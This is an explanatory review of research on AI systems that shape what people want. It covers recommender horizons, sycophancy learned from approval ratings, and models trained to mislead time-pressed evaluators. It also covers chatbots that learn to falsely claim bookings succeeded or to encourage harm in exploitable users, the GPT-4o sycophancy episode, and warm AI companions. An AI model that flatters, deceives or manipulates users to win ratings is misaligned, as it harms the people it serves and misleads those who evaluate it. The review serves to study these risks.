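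Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait could, however, make it worthwhile for the same system to instill habits that take weeks to develop. Influence also need not become steadily more or less worthwhile as the horizon grows. In another of their constructed cases, influence takes two steps and loses 10 points on each, then brings 9 points, 8, 7 and so on as its effect wears off. Doing nothing brings 1 point per step. Influence is optimal for horizons from 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones. Anyone adjusting the horizon therefore needs to know which kind of influence they are trying to prevent and what other influence the new horizon would make optimal.

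### Whose preferences should the system satisfy?

If no horizon removes the problem, the cause may be the objective. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose scores they count. They test each on Bob and on Derek, a reluctant poet based on an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he never gets round to writing. An AI assistant could motivate him to write, but he would then hate being a poet and score each step of that life at −10.

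| Whose preferences count | What is optimal for Bob | What is optimal for Derek |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| The person's at the end | Convert him | Make him a poet |
| The person's at the start | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
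| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| One set of preferences that the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Every set of preferences the person could have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

A system that counts only Bob's present preferences and looks only one step ahead protects him as long as he starts out as his original self. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, because that is what he wants now. It also chooses clickbait and gives up whatever it could achieve by planning further ahead.

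Counting only the person's final preferences restricts the system least of all, because any objections the person had before changing no longer count. Even with a horizon of one step, converting Bob scores +100 by his final preferences, while leaving him alone scores +10. The objective still has some appeal, because people are often better judges of an experience in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues consider it similar to standard RLHF, in which people judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot could then gain by flattering or misleading its judges, though whether chatbots learn to do so is an empirical question.

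If later preferences are the problem, the system could ignore them and serve the ones the person had at the start. It would then seem to gain nothing by changing what the person wants. Everitt and colleagues used a similar idea to keep their agent from interfering with its reward function in the grid of rocks and diamonds. With people, this approach can fail in two opposite ways. One is that it can lock in the preferences they started with. A therapy chatbot that serves the preferences its client had on arrival may encourage unhealthy thinking that the client would otherwise have come to question. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and later happens to lose interest in conspiracy theories, the system leads him back to them.

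Derek shows the opposite failure. He initially values poetry above everything else, so the assistant makes him a poet, which changes him into someone who hates writing poetry. It keeps encouraging him to write, however miserable he is, because it still goes by his initial preferences. An assistant that checked his current preferences before each step would stop once he hated the work, but by then it would already have changed him. So a system can have an influence incentive even when its reward doesn't depend on how the person feels after the change.

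It is also strange to hold people to their initial preferences for ever, since they grow up and learn. A more flexible standard is the preferences they would have had at each moment if the system had done nothing. This allows for ordinary development and avoids most lock-in. But left to himself, Derek would have gone on dreaming of being a poet, so under this standard the assistant still makes him one. It also leaves no room for improving on a person's natural development, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist.

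Designers could go further and forbid the system from influencing preferences at all. The system would then serve the person's preferences at each moment, but it could use only policies that let those preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. In most of the paper's examples, the only such policy is to do nothing.

A designer could pick one set of preferences as the right one, instead of relying on whatever preferences the person happens to have. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this in 2004, in which a machine would serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. If the designer picks well, the results are fine. But nobody can interview a person who has all the relevant knowledge and no biases, so the designer has to guess what such a person would say. Serving even the right preferences may also lead the person away from them, as it does with Derek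 if the designer decides that his ambition is what matters.

Carroll and colleagues propose the remaining objective themselves. A policy is acceptable only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under the preferences the person would have in each cognitive state they could reach. Among acceptable policies, the system picks one that it cannot improve under the preferences of one state without making it worse under those of another. This does not require comparing scores from different states, and it permits some influence. For example, suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but would rank staying stuck as worst in every possible state, so the system may encourage either career.

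The weakness of unanimity is that a single objector can block an action. The original Bob blocks the conspiracy theories, but the tired Diana also blocks the personal trainer. Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, so every objective in the table that leaves him alone also leaves her on the couch, unless the designer picks different preferences for the two of them. Unanimity also treats doing nothing as the safe option. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build a system that cannot act without some version of the person objecting.

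They conclude that all eight objectives either lead to undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no neat solution. Designers have to choose between a system that rarely does anything anyone could object to and one that relies on somebody's judgement about which changes are acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because parents, teachers and friends help people change in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it.

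That seems a fair reading of the examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often. The examples also understate the difficulty in one respect, because the system in them knows exactly what the person wants in every possible state and how each action would change the person, whereas a real system would have to learn this from clicks and ratings.

### Would a learning system find the opportunity?

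All these results concern optimal policies, and real recommenders are far from optimal. Most predict the response to one item at a time, which looks like a horizon of one step, though it can be hard to tell what horizon a system really has. YouTube's 2016 recommender chose each video by the predicted length of the user's whole session, which depends on what the system will recommend later in the session. Each time engineers retrain such a predictor on data from its latest version and release it again, they carry out one round of a standard reinforcement-learning procedure. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this leads to the same policy that planning over the whole session would produce. They add that noisy predictions, changing users and rules that keep the feed varied may weaken the effect in practice.

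The way engineers train a system can also give it a longer horizon. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if the system would not learn to act on it no matter how long it trained. They tested whether a common training method could lead a system to act on hidden incentives with the reward unchanged.

One of their tests was a game in which a learner plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now but raises it by a full point in the next round. The researchers trained the learners only on immediate reward, so they should never cooperate, and with ordinary training hardly any did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners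 often came to cooperate. Those that had cooperated in the previous round were now getting the extra point, so they scored well and the method copied them.

In this game, cooperation stands for any act that gives up reward now to improve the system's situation later, such as changing a user's tastes. The meal-kit software would likewise favour recipes that change tastes if it compared recipes by their results over a long enough period.

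Another version did not copy the winners. It had a single learner that used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience. In three of five runs, the learner still kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated, it was usually being rewarded for having cooperated the time before. Q-learning wrongly credited that reward to the present action.

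Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. A small neural network predicted which type of article each user would click on and put that type at the top of the page. Seeing an article there increased the user's interest in its topic. Users became more likely to return if they liked the top article and less likely if they didn't. The network's accuracy could therefore improve because it learned users' interests better, made those interests more predictable, or drove away users who were hard to predict.

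Over 20 trials, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Among networks of equal accuracy, those from population-based training had caused more change if their accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less if it was below. This suggests that a system has to be fairly competent before it can benefit from changing its users. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefits from its own earlier influence, nearly removed the effect in the simple games but did not work on the news site.

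In the simulation, ordinary training changed people's interests, but the researchers found that a different training method can make the change larger while the stated goal stays the same. A company that switched methods to improve its predictions might not think to check for this. The simulation cannot show that news sites change people's interests, because the researchers built that effect into it and say that the change happens "by construction".

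*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes an argument by Evans and Kasirzadeh that uses a causal diagram of a recommender system. The posts the system shows affect the user's state of mind, which affects how the user responds to later posts. If the system maximises the sum of all those responses, its present choice affects its future reward through the user's state of mind, so it has an incentive to influence the user. This conclusion depends on the diagram's assumption that posts affect users. A system with this incentive may still not act on it, because it has too little data or training to find the opportunity, or because the effect on users is too weak to be worth pursuing.

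A 2022 simulation by Micah Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell came a little closer to real conditions. Its recommender had to infer users' preferences, and how they were changing, from each user's history. But the researchers still assumed that a known formula linked preferences to choices and that everyone's preferences changed by the same rules.

The simulations leave open whether using real recommenders changes what people want, and whether the systems learn to take advantage of this. There is some evidence on the first question. The habit formation that Allcott and colleagues measured is one such change, but it comes from using the apps at all and might occur with any feed people enjoyed. The experiment with Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms is evidence against rapid, large effects on political hostility, but it provides little evidence about tastes or about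 changes that take years.

The second question is harder to answer from outside. Researchers usually need a platform's permission to study the effects of its recommender, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that companies rarely give it, since the findings could damage their reputation. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still described it as an open question whether recommenders trained with reinforcement learning discover harmful ways to influence users over the long term. A platform could test this by randomly assigning users to algorithms with shorter or longer horizons for a year, then asking both groups to choose from the same neutral selection of content. If the long-horizon group's choices had shifted more towards whatever earned the platform more engagement, that would be good evidence for Russell's claim.

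## Do models trained on people's approval learn to exploit them?

Outside researchers can rarely retrain a commercial recommender, but they can train a chatbot on people's approval and see what it learns. The behaviour they have studied most is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms the users' interests. The usual explanation is that people who compare two answers tend to prefer the more affirming one, the reward model learns to predict this preference, training then makes the chatbot more affirming, and its users reward affirmation again with high ratings and return visits. There is evidence for every step, but it is stronger for some than for others.

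### Do raters prefer to be agreed with?

An early study from Anthropic, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Newer evidence suggests this preference is weak on average. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public collections of human comparisons. They used a language model to grade how far each answer validated the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

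| Collection | Preferred answer was more validating | Equally validating | Less validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers playing the user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by members of the public) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Some of this preference is reasonable, because the user is often right. Cases where the user makes an invalid claim about morality or a relationship are a better test of whether raters reward flattery. In these cases, Chatbot Arena raters preferred the more validating answer 23 percentage points more often than the less validating one. In Community Alignment, raters preferred the less validating answer 2 points more often. How much raters reward flattery therefore seems to depend on who they are and what they are asked to judge.

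Even a weak preference can have a large effect once a system optimises for it. Leaving out the ties, the preferred answer was the more validating one in about 59 per cent of pairs in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. If the answers differed in no other way, a reward model that fitted these choices would give the more validating answer a lead of about 0.36 points. If β is the weight of RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the original model, ideal training multiplies the odds of the more validating answer by

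e^(0.36/β).

If a chatbot originally gives the validating answer one time in ten, training would raise that to about 14 per cent with β at 1, and to about 80 per cent with β at 0.1. These figures only show how the mechanism works, because real answers differ in many other ways and real training stops short of the ideal.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured amplification in a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with another language model as the judge. They picked 20 values that were likely to produce sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had a model write a marking guide for each. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of the model with a guide that favoured it and another with a guide that favoured the opposite. After 10 steps of training, the copies trained to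 favour the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than their counterparts. After 1,000 steps the gap was 3 points (39.9 against 36.9 per cent), and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. When the researchers used 20 random values instead, the gaps went in both directions.

### Wrong answers that look right

Older experiments tested whether training can teach models to exploit the people who judge their answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid people to decide whether the models' answers were correct. Evaluators had three minutes per question and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

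Training raised the share of answers that evaluators accepted by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. Evaluators also became worse at spotting mistakes. The share of wrong answers they accepted on the questions rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with another. For programs, it rose from 30 to 48 per cent.

Before training, a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it was more likely to come with a consistent argument and plausible invented statistics. Faulty programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running a few tests of their own, which those programs often passed. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators much less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

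The evaluators had three minutes, which is not long enough to read a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments), so they might have done better with more time. The programming reward also came from passing the two easiest tests available, not from human ratings. The researchers chose those tests to imitate the quick checks that students made. Still, developers collect many of their ratings from people in a hurry.

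### Chatbots selected for retention

Ratings are expensive to collect, but an app can record what its users do next for free. Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that act as friends or fictional characters, described an early attempt to use this data in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on up to 24 million replies from the app. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user sent another message. For each user message, the chatbot produced four possible replies, and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest. The chatbot's own weights stayed the same.

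In live tests, this selection made conversations up to 70 per cent longer. A separate month-long test on new users compared three definitions of a good reply.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

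The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back. Apparently, a reply can prompt another message without making someone want to return later. But retention is still a measure of engagement, and Irvine and colleagues did not examine whether users were better off. They also did not study what the winning replies said, so their results show that selecting for engagement works, but not that it works through flattery.

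### Finding the few who can be exploited

A year later, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot might learn from its users' ratings. Because training a chatbot to mislead real users would be unethical, they had other language models play the users and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, on this feedback in four settings.

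In one setting, a therapy chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, because they rewarded it for supporting them. In another, users asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Because users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, the chatbot learned to tell them it had made the booking. A third chatbot learned to leave out the risks when advising people who were unsure about doing something harmful, and a fourth learned to agree with extreme political opinions.

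These results are unsurprising if every user rewards bad behaviour, so the researchers reduced the share of such users in the therapy setting to 2 per cent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice.

Such a small minority is enough because the chatbot can tell users apart. Suppose that encouragement earns +1 from an exploitable user and −1 from anyone else, and that sound advice earns the reverse. A chatbot that had to treat everyone alike would average −0.96 by encouraging them and +0.96 by giving sound advice. One that can recognise the 2 per cent from what they write can earn +1 from every user by encouraging that group and giving the rest sound advice. Paid raters are harder to exploit because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer.

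The obvious precautions helped less than the researchers expected. Adding standard safety examples, until they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Those tests often missed the harmful behaviour because they contained few of the cues that triggered it. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming success and began to talk users out of their trips, for example by mentioning the weather. This resembles Dragan's hypothetical restaurant assistant, which gets its thumbs-up by changing what the user wants.

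The main doubt is whether real people give feedback like this. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users exploitable, and they say the way users rewarded harmful advice in one setting was unrealistic. They also tried training on longer conversations of up to ten steps, which in theory should create a stronger incentive to influence people. Training became unstable, and the harm did not clearly increase.

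### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Real users' ratings soon contributed to a public failure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that it praised poor ideas and endorsed risky plans. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

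The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose that the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering one 1.5 points ahead. If the main signal has 70 per cent of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.25. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer leads by 0.25, and training pushes the other way. (The numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its own.)

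OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. It changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o the next day. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

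This is the best real example of users' approval making a widely used chatbot worse. But the evidence is OpenAI's early explanation of its own mistake, in which the company said only that each change may have contributed. Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain the model without the thumbs-up signal to measure its effect. The episode shows that user trials may miss sycophancy, because users who enjoy it will say the new version is better.

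### Competing for an audience

A company or politician may also use a chatbot to win other people's approval. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each task, a model wrote two versions, 20 simulated people chose between them, and training reinforced the more popular one. In the version of the experiment shown here, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each text. Another language model then checked the texts for problems.

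| Share of texts with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful acts in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

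Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's most striking increase, 189 per cent, was in Qwen's disinformation rate, which rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Most of the other changes are small in absolute terms. Llama's posts became more popular with the simulated audience while containing less disinformation, so success did not require dishonesty.

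The simulated audience could not check claims against the facts. For example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Real shoppers might eventually leave a bad review. The one test with people covered only sales pitches, and they preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons.

### What affirmation does to the person affirmed

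In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often 11 leading models told people that what they had done was right. The models did so about 50 per cent more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models told 51 per cent of them that they were not at fault. A model that sides with the writer in about half of such one-sided cases is probably giving too much weight to who is asking, even though forum votes can be wrong.

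Two experiments with 1,604 people in total tested the effects. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either an affirming or a critical answer from a chatbot. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Afterwards, they rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

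| Affirming chatbot compared with critical one | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People nonetheless rated the affirming chatbot's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The results varied little with personality, demographics or attitudes to AI, so the effect does not seem confined to a small, vulnerable group.

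The effect on repair was about a third as large in the real conflicts, which are the better guide to ordinary use. The experiments also measured only what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised. They compared two chatbots, so some of the difference may come from the critical one persuading people that they had been wrong. That is still a reason for anyone who wants good advice to prefer the critical chatbot. But someone who leaves a conversation feeling vindicated has no obvious reason to give it a thumbs-down.

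*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, found a similar pattern in ratings of real conversations. They used an automated system to examine 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for "disempowerment potential". This is the risk that a conversation would leave someone with a distorted picture of reality, with value judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their own values. Examples include confirming a user's belief that others are persecuting them, and writing a whole message to a partner that the user then seems to send unchanged.

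Severe cases were rare, occurring in roughly one conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. With hundreds of millions of people using chatbots, even these rates would mean many cases.

Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than usual. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that the user had acted on the chatbot's judgement or words, often with regret. But users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated those conversations highly. A developer who trained on the ratings would therefore get some useful warnings about bad advice, but few from people who still believed something false. The study could not follow users after their conversations, and people who rate conversations may not be typical.

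### How current models score

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on about 3,300 messages designed to elicit agreement with claims that didn't deserve it. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 to 48 per cent, with Claude models near the low end. Nearly all developers train on approval in some form, so such a wide range suggests that sycophancy depends heavily on how they do it. The messages were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't measure how often these models flatter people in everyday use. The newest models tested date from early 2026, and developers have released others since.

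Models were also more sycophantic towards people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. The average rate was 34 per cent when the message suggested that its writer was closed to other views, and 14 per cent when it suggested openness. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, while somebody else's profile had almost no effect. The user's profile increased such agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21 points (GPT-4o Mini).

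Many assistants now keep such profiles to give more relevant answers. The same information could help a model trained on users' ratings recognise which users reward flattery, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment did. But the profiles in the 14-model test were synthetic, and the effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

### What counts as sycophancy?

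These results are hard to compare because researchers do not agree on what they are measuring. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found that researchers test for sycophancy in five ways. They give the model a description of the user, ask it whether it is sure, put misleading words in the question, show it an image with a false caption, or have another model judge its answers. None of the reviewed studies measured whether people found the answers sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues also note that adapting to a user's stated views may be hard to distinguish from legitimate personalisation.

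The same answer can be sycophantic under one definition but not under another. If a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did nothing wrong, the model has disagreed with the user, so a test that counts agreement would not count the answer as sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues would count it as sycophantic if it reassures the user that their actions were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues try to solve the problem by first deciding whether the user's claim deserves agreement. Their automated grader matched the majority judgement of three people on 92 per cent of 299 answers, but all three co-wrote the paper.

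A bad definition can also lead to a bad remedy. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on a test that consisted only of asking "are you sure?", but it would also never correct a real mistake that a user pointed out. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how often four small models gave up a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one, and how often they corrected a wrong answer after seeing good evidence.

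Before this training, the models often gave up correct answers under pressure and often corrected wrong ones when shown evidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 71 and 61 per cent. Training it to resist pressure on a set of fact-checking questions cut the first rate on that set by 33 percentage points, but it also cut the rate of justified corrections by about 50 points, because the model had become less likely to change its answers in general. On questions about little-known people and things, however, the same kind of training made it better at both resisting pressure and correcting its mistakes. Training on both goals at once usually worked better than training on resistance alone, although it still failed on some combinations of model and question set.

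Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components were involved when models gave way to pressure and when they responded to evidence, which may be why the two are hard to separate. The models they studied have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate the two more easily. The low scores of some Claude models don't settle whether they do, because that test did not measure whether a model changes its mind when it should.

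Some users don't want developers to remove sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed about 3,600 Reddit posts about ChatGPT and 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users found the flattery irritating, and some tested for it by presenting a deliberately bad business idea or pretending that their own work was someone else's. Others, including people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, said they sought out affirming replies for support. Noshin and colleagues conclude that eliminating sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Developers could keep much of what these users value, because a reply can be kind to someone in distress without agreeing with anything false. But the study's evidence that affirmation helps comes mostly from users' own reports. Those may not be a reliable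 guide, since people who tried GPT-4o's April update before its release also liked it.

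## Do people come to want AI companions that do them no good?

Some of the Reddit users who sought affirming replies from ChatGPT were using it for company. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone talks to as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its makers intended that. In a 2025 survey of 2,028 British adults, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so every day. They mostly used general-purpose chatbots, and few used apps built for companionship.

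The survey was the first step of an experiment by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether wanting and liking can separate in chatbot users, as they did in Berridge's rats.

### Setting the dose

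Kirk and colleagues call a chatbot relationship-seeking if it jokes, expresses emotions, claims experiences of its own, gradually reveals things about itself and shows a personal interest in the user. To control how strongly a chatbot did this, they used a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. At one of the middle layers of Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers replaced the activations *h* with

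h + λv,

where *v* is the steering vector and λ is the dose. To find *v*, they gathered about 16,000 examples, each with a warm and a detached reply to the same message. Training adjusted *v* until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the detached ones more likely. The trials used five doses, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (very warm).

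The researchers steered the models, which is harder than instructing them to be friendly, because users can talk a model out of such an instruction. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different manner halfway through, models following an instruction shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

Steering also changed the model's sycophancy score, which rose from 37 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 per cent at +1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trials used. Some of the warm chatbot's effects may therefore come from flattery.

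### Four weeks of conversation

In the main trial, the 2,028 adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, a type of topic (their own emotional life or British policy debates) and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. In both trials, the researchers mainly compared the two warm doses with the two cold ones.

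After every conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warm versions, whose rating fell by 0.17 points per session, and the rest from people growing to like the cold ones, whose rating rose by 0.19. Participants found the two about equally helpful throughout.

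The researchers' main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each week, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Those with a warm chatbot scored 6 points higher on average. Distress rose by about 2 points a week in every group, and slightly faster with warmer chatbots. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so it may partly be a reaction to the end of the study. Over the same month, participants came to feel less understood by the chatbot, and this happened faster with warmer chatbots.

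A month with a warm chatbot also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by about 6 points out of 100, compared with a month with a cold one. A single session had no detectable effect a month later. Because assignment was random, the warmth probably caused the increase. This is direct evidence that a chatbot's manner can change what people want from chatbots, although people may not act on their stated intentions.

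At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them an unpaid chance to say goodbye, so that they had a measure that didn't rely on self-report. About 44 per cent accepted, and they reported much more separation distress than those who left at once. But people with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

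### Did it do them any good?

Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being before and after the month, and combined them into scores for emotional and social health. Warmth made no detectable difference to either. For emotional health, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which rules out a benefit as large as the 0.09 that people gained, on a different index, from four weeks without Facebook. For social health, it ran from −0.02 to +0.10, so a small benefit is still possible.

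Warm chatbots slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but the effect shrank over the month. And 93 per cent of participants said they had enjoyed the study, though none of the health scales would measure that enjoyment.

These results compare warm chatbots with cold ones, so they don't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one. The closest available comparison is between the two trials. People who debated policy for a month ended with slightly better emotional health than people who had only one session, while those who talked about their feelings ended about the same. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may have deprived people of an opportunity without directly harming them. But they didn't randomly assign people between the trials, and people who stay for a month of daily sessions may differ from people who come for one. Within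 the main trial, which did use random assignment, those who discussed their feelings ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed policy.

### Wanting more and liking less

Averages can hide people whose wanting and liking moved in opposite directions. The researchers therefore estimated separate trends for each person's separation distress and for their ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was.

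| | Wanted it more over time | Wanted it less over time |
|---|---|---|
| **Liked it more over time** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liked it less over time** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0 per cent who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less showed a pattern that Kirk and colleagues associate with dependency. The pattern was more common with warm chatbots than with cold ones, with about one extra case for every 23 people. There was one extra case for every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot instead of policy debates with a cold one.

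One in 23 is a difference of about 4 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, it implies that roughly 25 per cent of people with warm chatbots showed the pattern, against 21 per cent with cold ones. So most of the people who showed it with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one too. Some people may become attached to any chatbot they talk to every day. Others may have shown the pattern by chance, because the classification used only the direction of each trend, so a person whose liking barely fell counted the same as one whose liking collapsed.

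The measure of wanting also differs from Berridge's. A questionnaire about sadness can't detect a pull that people are unaware of, like the cocaine users' pull toward the "worthless" button. It may also measure something other than wanting, since people are often sad when a pleasant thing ends. A more direct measure would have been how often people came back to the chatbot when they could use it as much as they liked.

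### Are companions a superstimulus?

The most appealing dose of friendliness was +0.5. It produced the highest ratings, the most attachment and the strongest intention to seek AI companionship. People liked the chatbot less at +1, so friendliness did not work on them as size works on the oystercatcher. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. Claims of lived experience may put people off when they know they are talking to software.

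This rules out the simplest version of the superstimulus story, but it offers little protection against a system that learns from approval, because such a system would stop at the dose people liked best. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by nearly one point a year on a 10-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28, much closer to the most appealing dose than to the coldest. Developers usually collect ratings of single conversations, and the warm chatbot had its biggest advantage in the first session.

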